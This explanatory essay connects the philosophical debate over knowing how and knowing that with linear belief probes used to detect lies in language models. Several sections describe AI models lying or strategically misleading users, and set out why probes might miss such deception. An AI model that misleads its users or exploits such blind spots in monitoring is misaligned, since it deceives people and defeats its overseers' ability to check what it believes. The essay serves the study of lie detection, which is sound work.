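# Knowing how, knowing that, and what probes can tell us about a model's beliefs

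## What do belief probes look for, and what might they miss?

A belief probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal states to find out which statements the model takes to be true. Its main use in AI safety is lie detection, since a researcher who could read a model's beliefs could compare them with what the model says.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) calls the wider aim propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and it can be true or false. Chalmers argues that finding single concepts inside a model is not enough, because if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

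Philosophers have disputed since the 1940s whether skills consist of propositions. If some do not, a model might be good at misleading people without containing anything a belief probe could find.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. In the standard account, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two increments and adds them to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network,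 which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention increment + feed-forward increment.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one.

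A network's weights are numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns inputs into activations, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input, and they change with every token. Chalmers connects these to an old distinction between standing beliefs and current judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and a network's counterpart of such a standing belief would lie in its weights. A judgement that someone is making right now has its counterpart in the activations. Probes read activations, so they can only detect what is active while the model processes a particular text.

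### How researchers fit a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. She collects a large set of statements whose truth she knows, such as "Turin is in Italy" (true) and "Turin is in Norway" (false). She feeds each one to the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token, so that every statement yields one vector x. The probe consists of a list of coefficients w, one for each entry of x, and a constant b. Its score for a statement is

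w·x + b,

that is, each activation times its coefficient, all added up, plus the constant. With only two activations, x = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. A logistic function turns this into a probability of about 0.82 that the statement is true. If the researcher sets the threshold at a score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half, the probe classifies the statement as true.

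Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this is a convex problem. Fitting therefore cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so that cannot be why a linear probe fails.

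A probe can also succeed too easily. With thousands of coefficients and few examples, it can match almost any labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore set some statements aside and test the probe only on those. If it sorts them well, their truth is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the activations on examples it was not fitted to.

Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places in the network without changing it. In their test on handwritten digits, a probe made errors 8% of the time on raw images and 2% of the time after the images passed through a network with random, untrained weights. A probe can therefore decode information that the network never learned to represent, so researchers need further evidence before they can call a decodable state a belief.

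Lie detectors are built the same way, but with different labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, pairs each question with the model's reply and labels whether the reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

### How to read an AUROC

A lower threshold catches more lies but also raises more false alarms, so many studies report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

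Suppose a detector scores five replies, of which three are lies, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two are honest, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, all except the lie at 0.3 and the honest reply at 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank honest replies above lies, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.1 would be a good one if its user flipped the sign of its scores.

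A high AUROC does not guarantee a convenient threshold. A threshold of 0.55 would catch two of the three lies here with no false alarms, but catching the third would also mean flagging an honest reply.

### Knowing how, knowing that, and lying

A woman who has cycled for twenty years knows how to keep her balance on a bicycle, but she may be unable to explain how she does it. The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used this case and added that a cyclist may even be entirely wrong about what she does and still cycle just as well. Her knowledge that Turin is in Italy seems different, because she can state it and it consists in getting a fact right.

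Philosophers call the cyclist's kind of knowledge "knowing how" and knowledge of facts "knowing that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lists playing the piano, making a pie and speaking among the things people know how to do. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, and philosophers have debated this since.

Lie detection depends on "knowing that", or at least on "believing that". On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner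 has still lied because he believed his statement was false.

A lie is therefore a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes, and a lie detector needs access to both. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call the statement S and the belief B. A model lies when S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S. It is inaccurate when B differs from the truth. S appears in the output but B may not, so Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same matter three times without any pressure to lie, and credit it with a belief only if its answers agree. This works if the model answers honestly when nothing pushes it to lie. A probe would be more useful, since it could in principle recover B from the activations even when the model never answers honestly.

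Lying is only one way of misleading people. The *Definition of Lying and Deception* entry also describes Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she was on a date with Valentino the night before. Mary believes what she says, so S and B match, and on the traditional definition she has not lied. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) deliberately exclude true statements that mislead. Their probes target "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false.

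*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines the broader category, strategic deception, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Mary's reply would fit this definition if she made a habit of such replies. Doing this well takes some skill, because she has to pick a truth that seems to answer the question and say it in a way that doesn't invite follow-up questions.

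### The challenge to belief probes

The worry about belief probes can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Belief probes detect propositions that a model encodes in its activations.
2. A system can exercise a skill without encoding the propositions that describe the skill.
3. Misleading people may be such a skill.
4. So a belief probe may find nothing in a model that misleads people well.

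Premise 1 describes the instrument. Premise 2 generalises from the cyclist, who can balance without being able to say how, although her inability to say it does not show whether something inside her encodes it. Premise 3 applies the same idea to a social skill. Chalmers similarly observes that a model could be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, since sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait. Researchers who find a feature that is active whenever a model is sycophantic may be tempted to say that the model has the concept in mind, but this does not follow. Smith and colleagues likewise think it conceivable that an agent could be described well in terms of beliefs and goals without having any easily accessible internal representation of them.

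Mary has to know about the date to steer around it, and a model in her place might well encode the corresponding fact. But it might lack any proposition about the method, such as that people stop asking once they have heard about an illness. It might also lack the proposition that it is misleading anyone. The argument is much more ambitious if all of these are supposed to be missing than if only the last two are.

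The conclusion also matters more for some uses of probes than for others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that the model has no hidden goal. The challenge threatens the strong hope most directly, because a developer relying on it would treat the probe's failure to detect a lie as evidence that the model isn't lying.

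### Three reasons why a probe might find nothing

A probe can fail because it reads the wrong layer or the wrong token, so researchers try several. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, take activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Even a probe that reads the right place can find nothing, for three different reasons.

**The content is encoded, but not linearly.** Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and a statement is encoded as true when they differ and false when they are equal. Multiplying the two numbers recovers the answer, but a linear probe can't. Whatever its weights, its scores for the two true cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2b, where b is the probe's constant term. Its scores for the two false cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also add up to 2b, so the two true cases can't both score above a threshold while both false cases score below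 it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. The remedy is to replace the weighted sum with a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network.

**The content is linearly encoded, but the probe was fitted to the wrong label.** *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and reports that they differ most in their training data. Some developers describe their probes as deception probes, although the training labels often amount to labels for lies. A probe trained on such labels could give Mary's reply a low score, which would be correct under those labels, even if a different direction in the same activations encoded the fact about the date. A probe may also learn to detect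 only the type of lie in its training data, which is why *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* tests its probes on types they were not trained on.

Researchers may also mislabel examples because they are mistaken about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues consider a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of saying something false. A researcher who labels all such replies as lies could be training or testing a probe on examples that aren't lies.

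**No activation encodes the content.** The reflex version of the green-sky model is a simple case. Its weights produce the sentence in response to the right question, and no intermediate state marks the sentence as false. Something inside the model still causes the behaviour, but there is no proposition for a probe to recover, however flexible the classifier or good the labels. A single reflex is not much of a skill, though. To support the conclusion, a model would have to mislead people flexibly, across topics and audiences, while lacking the relevant propositions.

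The argument depends on this third reason. In the other two cases, the model does encode the proposition, so premise 2 doesn't explain the failure, and a better probe or better labels would fix it. A null result from one linear probe isn't enough to determine which of the three reasons applies.

Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by testing their probes on a signal they know is there. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, replaces some of a model's activations with a random direction and confirms that a linear probe can detect the change. This kind of check shows that the probe can detect the kind of signal the researchers planted. But a model that misleads people might encode what it is doing in another form, and the check would not reveal that.

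## Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

According to premise 2 of the challenge to belief probes, a system can exercise a skill without encoding the propositions that describe it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a similar claim in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, thought that an action is intelligent only because the agent also considers propositions, in particular rules about what to do. Ryle called this view the intellectualist legend and attacked it again in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

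Ryle himself held that a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner, rather than two things, thinking and then acting. Similarly, a dancer's grace is the way she moves, not an additional movement.

Ryle distinguishes skills from habits, though both can produce reliable performance. Drill gives an army recruit habits, such as marching in step, that he can carry out perfectly without using his intelligence, much as a circus seal performs its tricks. When he learns a skill, such as shooting or reading maps, he also learns to notice and correct his mistakes. By this standard, the reflex version of the green-sky model has only a habit.

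### The regress argument

Ryle's main argument is that if the intellectualists were right, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the contemplation argument, has three premises:

1. Anyone who does something employs her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
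3. To employ her knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose a chess player castles, using her knowledge of how to castle. If the intellectualists are right, this is knowledge of a proposition about where to put the king and the rook, and to use it she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate it. That is knowledge of a further proposition, which she must contemplate too, and so on without end, so she could never castle. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody could get started by borrowing money because nobody has any.

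People do castle, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the intellectualist premise, but Carl Ginet argued in 1975 that the false one is the premise about contemplation. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, which shows that she knows this will open the door, yet she does it automatically, without formulating a proposition aloud or in her head. Ginet concluded that people can act on what they know without contemplating it, which is compatible with intellectualism. Some scholars think Ryle never meant to establish more than this.

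The premise about action is also too broad. Ryle himself contrasted a clown, who tumbles on purpose, with a clumsy person who trips. Only the clown uses knowledge of how to tumble, so it seems the premise should cover only intentional actions. This stops the regress, provided that people can contemplate propositions without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she need not intend to think about it. Alva Noë suggested that she might contemplate the proposition intentionally but unconsciously. She might, but the regress requires this to happen every time anyone uses a fact, and there is little reason to believe it does.

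The employment version of the argument assumes that using a known proposition takes know-how, and that this know-how is a separate state from knowing the proposition. The chess player then needs to know how to use her proposition about castling. If that is knowledge of another proposition, she needs to know how to use that one as well, and so on. This version doesn't rely on contemplation, so Ginet's door-opener example doesn't answer it. Intellectualists reply that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action, because a known fact can guide what someone does without a separate act of applying it. They add that if using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take further know-how, so Ryle would face a regress of his own.

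Brian Weatherson revived the argument in 2017 by replacing intentional actions with intelligent performances. When a driver remembers to check her blind spot while reversing, her remembering is intelligent but not intentional. Using the right fact at the right moment seems intelligent in the same way, so it too would require know-how. One reply is that such a performance is evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This seems unlikely to be true of every case, since some people are much better than others at choosing which fact to use.

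Ryle's lecture contains another regress, taken from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this and still doesn't see it. She can keep adding propositions forever without helping him. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from premises to conclusion, an ability that no extra premise can supply. Stanley replies that a pupil who won't draw the conclusion hasn't fully understood the word "if", since understanding it involves a disposition to draw such conclusions. This theory of meaning is controversial. It also supports part of Ryle's view, because it makes an ability part of knowing the proposition.

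Carroll's puzzle supports a narrow version of premise 2. A language model's weights have to turn any propositions it encodes into further activations and finally into words. The model can't rely on an encoded instruction for every step, because it would have to process that instruction too. It must therefore have some abilities that don't depend on encoded propositions about how to exercise them. But these abilities may be very basic, and a model could use them to work with any number of encoded propositions about its listener, which a probe could then find.

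### The chess player who knows every maxim

Ryle's second argument doesn't depend on a regress. A clever chess player tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them and can recite them, but still plays badly. An intellectualist might say that he has only learned the maxims by rote and would play well if he thought of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replies that a stupid player is unlikely to think of it then, and that even if he did by luck, he might not see that it applied, or how to apply it.

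If this is right, knowing the propositions is not sufficient for having the skill. But Premise 2 requires that someone can have the skill without knowing the propositions. A model that encoded every maxim and played badly would be a problem for intellectualists, but it would contain nothing that a probe would miss.

Ryle argues for the converse much more briefly. He says a girl might be a clever cook without ever considering a generalisation about which steps lead to which results. Intellectualists can answer that she knows these generalisations implicitly. Ryle dismisses this answer as a "shuffle", because they assume that know-how must consist of known facts while conceding that nobody need ever find the cook acknowledging those facts.

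He has a point, but he describes only what the cook has thought about. Her brain might still encode the generalisations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later raised a similar question about a chess program whose style of play an observer could sum up in a rule that its programmers had never written down.

### Stanley and Williamson's intellectualism

Ryle's view prevailed among philosophers until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it with an argument from grammar. "Anna knows where her piano is" is true if Anna knows a proposition that answers the question of where it is, for example that it is in the hall. "Anna knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows a proposition that answers the question of how she could play it. She needs only one such answer, since a person with a single recipe knows how to make pasta. On their account,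 a person knows how to do something if there is some relevant way of doing it that she knows is a way for her to do it. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) holds that people can swim, cycle and cook "solely in virtue of" their knowledge of facts about these activities.

Other languages complicate the grammatical argument. French and Italian speakers can say that Marie "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a verb for knowing how to do something that never takes a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists reply that if such sentences correctly translate the English ones, they must be true under the same conditions. Even if that is correct, grammar is at best indirect evidence about what goes on inside a person who knows how to swim.

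A second argument for intellectualism concerns intentional action. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting the right wire at random hasn't defused it intentionally, plausibly because she didn't know that cutting this wire was the way to do it. If intentional action always requires knowing the means, then factual knowledge accompanies know-how whenever people exercise it intentionally. Kieran Setiya disagrees, arguing that a man who has recovered from paralysis without realising it can intentionally clench his fist even though he doesn't believe that he will succeed.

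Both sides agree that a reliable ability isn't enough for know-how. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She can annoy him whenever she tries, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. A model might similarly mislead its users through some feature of its replies unrelated to its goal. On either theory, such a model wouldn't know how to mislead its users, though it would still misinform them.

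### Swimming and practical modes of presentation

Intellectualists still have to answer the insufficiency argument. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." He believes her, and she is right, so he now knows that this way of swimming is a way for him to swim. But he may still drown if he jumps in. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) describes the same gap in football, where a player may know that kicking the ball in a certain way would score a goal without knowing how to score.

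Stanley and Williamson respond that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in the right way. Philosophers call a way of thinking about something a mode of presentation. For example, someone can think of Venus as the morning star without realising that it is also the evening star. The beginner thinks of the way of swimming as what that person over there is doing. Stanley and Williamson hold that know-how requires thinking of it under a practical mode of presentation, as a swimmer does.

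Several critics have called this notion obscure. John Koethe worries that it presupposes know-how. If thinking of swimming practically just means thinking of it the way people who know how to swim do, then the theory hasn't explained what knowing how to swim is.

Stanley later considered an answer that doesn't need practical modes of presentation. "You could swim like that" may mean that the beginner could do so after training or in his present physical state. He knows only the first, whereas know-how requires knowing the second. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) describes a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state. This is true, since her body hasn't changed, but she would still drown. Glick also argues that practical modes of presentation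 don't solve the problem.

### Know-how as a program

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain what a practical mode of presentation is without mentioning know-how. *Practical Senses* (2015) models it on computer programs, and in particular on operational semantics, which defines a program's meaning by the steps a machine takes to run it. A practical sense, as she calls it, breaks a task into instructions that the system can already carry out.

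A machine that can multiply in a single operation needs only a one-step program to multiply 3 by 4, while a machine that can only add needs a program that computes 4 + 4 + 4. The two programs represent the same task in terms of different abilities. The beginner at the pool has no program for swimming whose steps he can execute. Anyone who has such a program can swim, so knowing the proposition in this practical way guarantees the ability that the beginner lacks.

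The account also explains why people learn skills gradually. Ryle thought this counted against intellectualism, since a person can learn a fact all at once. Pavese can reply that it takes practice to acquire a program and the abilities it draws on.

The instructions have to stop at some point, though. The machine that adds doesn't need instructions for adding, and if it did, it would need something else it could do without instructions. This fits Ryle's point about the pupil, who needs to be able to make a basic move, not just have another sentence about it. Pavese's theory is still a form of intellectualism, because it treats complex skills as knowledge of propositions, but it rests that knowledge on elementary abilities.

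Pavese's *Practical Representation* compares the system that controls a person's movements to an electronic keyboard. One keyboard needs four key presses to play a sequence of four notes, while another has a button that plays all four. Practice similarly lets the motor system combine several commands into one. Two people with the same skill may therefore store it differently, and so may one person before and after a month of practice. A researcher who learns how one system represents a skill can't assume that another represents it the same way.

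Instructions are also a problem for a truth probe, because an instruction such as "add 4" is neither true nor false and so can't be labeled as either. Ryle noted that nobody can affirm or deny Mrs Beeton's recipes, and counted this against intellectualism. Pavese answers that an instruction can be correct or incorrect relative to what the agent is trying to do. An intellectualist can add that the proposition that following these instructions is a way to do the task is either true or false. But a system that contained only the instructions could still do the task, and there might be nothing in it for a truth probe to classify.

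### Learning without remembering

Some opponents of intellectualism appeal to psychology, particularly to patients with amnesia. The best-known is H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events, and he had lost those from the few years before the operation.

In a study Brenda Milner reported in 1962, H.M. traced the outline of a five-pointed star ten times while he could see it only in a mirror. His tracing improved over the trials, although he couldn't store any new facts about how to do it.

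The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument against intellectualism as follows. Psychologists distinguish a declarative system, which stores facts and events, from a procedural system, which stores motor skills, and H.M.'s case suggests that the two are separate. If only the procedural system stores the knowledge of how to trace the star, and the declarative system stores all of a person's knowledge of facts, then knowing how to trace the star didn't require H.M. to know any facts.

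Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, as well as Pavese, replied in 2013 that H.M. did rely on facts. Before each trial, someone had to explain the task to him again, and until then he couldn't intentionally do it. His know-how therefore seems to have depended on both systems. This is a good objection to the claim that it depended only on the procedural system, but H.M. needed the instructions as much on the tenth trial as on the first, so they can't explain why he got better.

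Opponents can therefore retreat to the weaker claim that factual knowledge is only part of know-how, which Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept. Yuri Cath suggests instead that what the procedural system stores may be a precondition for know-how rather than part of it. Pavese counts the procedural system's representations among the practical representations that intellectualists need anyway.

Ideomotor apraxia shows roughly the reverse pattern. Patients can explain how to do a task such as brushing their teeth, but they can't mime it when asked, even though they are neither paralysed nor weak. A patient who can't pick up the phone on request may do so without difficulty when it rings. Pavese uses these patients to answer the objection that we needn't credit the motor system with representations, just as we needn't credit a rifle with representing firing when someone pulls the trigger. The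 patients make organised movements that differ from the ones they intend, and Pavese argues that the natural way to describe this is that their motor commands represent the wrong task.

Neither disorder shows that a skill can exist without an internal state that encodes its content. H.M. couldn't recall having practised, but his brain must have changed in some way that improved his tracing. A scientist with suitable recordings might have been able to decode what he had learned, whether or not he could remember it as a fact. Mirror tracing is also very different from misleading someone in conversation, which depends much more on what the other person knows and is likely to ask.

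### How far apart are the two sides?

*Ryle vs. intellectualism* (Brandt, 2025) argues that the contrast between Ryle's position and that of Stanley and Williamson is less clear than philosophers commonly assume. Brandt blames Stanley and Williamson, who he thinks never gave a clear and meaningful account of know-how. He traces this failure to their method of philosophical analysis, which Ryle had also used but gave up before he wrote about know-how. *Bridging the Intellectualist Divide* (Navarro Reyes, 2019) also suggests that the two sides may be easier to reconcile than they seem, but on the grounds that Stanley and others have misread Ryle.

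Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that the current debate is about whether know-how is knowledge of propositions, while Ryle was mainly interested in what makes an action intelligent. On Small's reading, Ryle denied that an inner mental cause of any kind makes an action intelligent. If researchers found a state inside a model that caused all its skilful behaviour and had no propositional content, many anti-intellectualists today would welcome the finding, but Ryle would still deny that the state made the behaviour intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* similarly warns that bringing mental representations into the dispute begs the question against him.

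Premise 2 is about what a system encodes, so it belongs to the debate Ryle wanted to avoid. His examples can make the premise more plausible but can't establish it.

### What the debate implies for probes

Suppose a model misleads people skilfully and a probe finds no proposition about how to do it. This wouldn't refute intellectualism, because intellectualists don't say in what format a person or machine has to store what it knows. Ginet's reply to the regress, that people use facts without bringing them to mind, makes their view even harder to test in this way. A model's knowledge of how to mislead might likewise shape its replies through its weights, without any activation that encodes the proposition.

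Some intellectualists ask for even less. When ball players catch a ball, they repeatedly shift their gaze ahead of it, although they believe they are watching it the whole time. They seem to know how to catch a ball but have a false belief about how they do it. Intellectualists can reply that the players also have a true belief about this, if believing something is just being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends this conception of belief, which makes the players' behaviour enough to credit them with the true belief, whether or not anything in their heads encodes it. An intellectualist who accepts this conception can also accept premise 2.

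Even if a model encodes the proposition, researchers may not know how to label it. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who can't explain how he fights left-handers but can re-enact it and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He is stating a proposition, but he uses "this" to refer to his method instead of describing it. Researchers would have a hard time collecting labelled examples of a method that nobody can put into words.

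If the probe does find a relevant proposition, anti-intellectualists can accept the result, since they deny only that know-how consists in knowing propositions. Ryle thought that an expert must act judiciously and may also make judgements about what she is doing. He also accepted that people can extract principles from the practice of those who know how to fish or cook.

In an example from Cath, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book in which, unknown to him, almost everything else is wrong. Cath thinks that Charlie knows how to change the bulb, although his belief about how to do it is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge. If Cath is right, know-how isn't a kind of knowing that. Charlie has the belief whether or not it counts as knowledge, and a belief probe's result wouldn't depend on how he acquired it.

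In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington go further than Ryle, arguing that knowing that is itself a kind of knowing how. They think that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact and use it to guide action. They hold that brains are full of representations but doubt that sentences beginning with "that" capture their content well, because typical neural representations change continuously to track what is likely to happen next and can't be negated or joined as sentences can. If a language model worked like this, a probe might still recover much about its listener from its activations, but the sentence a researcher used to describe the finding would be a rough translation of what the model represents.

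Neither view settles whether premise 2 is true without a further claim about how systems store and use what they know. An intellectualist could reject the premise if every system that uses a known proposition also encodes it in some internal state while using it. An anti-intellectualist could accept the premise if learning a skill sometimes leaves no encoding of the propositions that describe the skill. Neither of these claims follows from a theory of know-how, and the verdict on premise 2 could well be different for H.M.'s tracing than for a language model's chess.

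## How can a system follow a rule it does not represent?

Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents who acted on it could usually chase the program's queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". His example makes premise 2 easier to examine because a programmer can inspect a program much more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a cyclist's brain.

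Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make the designer's remark true. He first sets aside a case he finds boring, in which the program has no rule about queens, only a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the machine will construct the goal "deploy the queen" while it is running. Someone could find this goal by inspecting the machine's memory during the game, but not by reading only the code. Similarly, a probe could detect a proposition in a language model's activations that nobody would find by examining its weights. To exclude the chess case, Cummins assumes that the machine never constructs such a goal.

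### Information without a symbol

The order in which a program does things can carry information. Cummins describes a system that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, because otherwise it would not have got that far. It doesn't need to store a sentence saying so. Cummins calls this control-implicit information and says that almost every program relies on it.

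A chess program could regularly bring its queen out early without representing a rule that tells it to. Suppose it considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and stops at the first acceptable move. This should keep the queen at home. But its programmers wrote the scoring routine with the later stages of the game in mind, so it favours aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the moves of one piece after another until it reaches the queen.

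A probe might still work on the circuit tester. The machine has to keep track of which instruction it is executing, and a classifier could use this record to detect that the power supply had passed its check, even though the machine has no symbol for that fact. A probe can therefore decode something that the system does not explicitly represent. To represent it explicitly, the system would need an internal state that stands for it and that the system uses as standing for it.

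Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and the number of intersections and houses to pass. If they led to the bus depot, the traveller could fairly complain that they were wrong, so in some sense they carry the information that he lives in a certain place. But if she also has directions of this kind to Paul's house, she can't work out whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place unless she follows both sets or traces them on a map.

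In chess, the opponents can have the same role as the streets. A program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might exploit them until it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins thinks it would be misleading to say that this program believes it should bring its queen out early; the opponent, if anyone, has that goal.

This case is harder for a probe because part of the information isn't in the machine. A language model could similarly mislead people if its habits of phrasing led them to a false conclusion only because of what they tend to assume. Researchers would have to study the readers as well as the model to discover this. Such a model might not have a skill, though. It could be more like Susie, who annoys Joe by tapping on a cigarette packet without noticing.

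### Executing a rule and believing it

The program might also contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the machine then believes it should get its queen out early, even though this looks like the clearest case of a program with that belief. In his view, the programmer had the belief, and the machine merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

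Cummins's reason is that a system believes something only if it represents it, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can reassess it in light of evidence. The machine's record of the board roughly meets these conditions. It represents where the pieces are and that the game is at an early stage, and the machine uses both to choose a move. The machine can't use the queen rule this way, because it can't combine the rule with other information or detect that the rule is making it lose games.

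Cummins argues that storing the program on the machine's disk doesn't mean the machine represents the rule, because the file is data for a different system, the interpreter, which reads the instructions and carries them out. If engineers built the same program into the wiring, nothing would read it, but the machine would play the same chess. Similarly, the software that runs a language model reads the weights from a file, but the model doesn't receive them as input. The model would execute a rule that existed only in its weights, so on Cummins's view the rule wouldn't be a belief. This is in tension with Chalmers's suggestion that a network's standing beliefs lie in its weights, at least for content that the weights never bring into the activations.

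Even a rule that a system stores in memory differs from the corresponding fact. Cummins compares an expert at repairing appliances with a novice. The expert has the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". The novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and has to infer from this that she should check the plug. She will be slower than the expert and make different mistakes. Cummins concludes that they know different things, rather than the same thing in two formats. A researcher who labelled examples with the novice's proposition might therefore be looking for something the expert doesn't use.

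Cummins thinks that programs built from such if-then rules show that a system can have a cognitive skill without knowing what skilled people typically know. This comes close to premise 2. But his chess machine couldn't play without representing the board. A model that misled people in the same way would encode the conversation, and probably the facts it was avoiding, and would lack only the maxim. It would resemble a version of Mary who knows about the date but has no proposition about her method, which is the less ambitious form of the challenge.

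### Dennett's tacit representations

In his 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett was more willing than Cummins to describe such systems in mental terms. Spitzer (2016) discusses the essay in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. By Dennett's definitions, a system explicitly represents what it physically stores in a form it can interpret and use, and implicitly represents whatever follows logically from this. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

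Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, it displays 4 without looking up this sum or consulting a rule of arithmetic. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results. Its circuits make it behave as the rules require, and Dennett says it represents those rules tacitly. Another calculator could display the same answers by looking them up in a stored table, which would represent them explicitly.

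Dennett argues that some of a mind's competence must be tacit, using a regress that resembles Ryle's. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, illustrates it with a player who decides on a legal move by consulting a chessboard in her mind. She still has to work out how a knight can move on the mental board, and if she looks up a rule, something has to apply it. Like Carroll's puzzle, the regress shows only that a system needs some tacit competence, which may be no more than the ability to apply rules.

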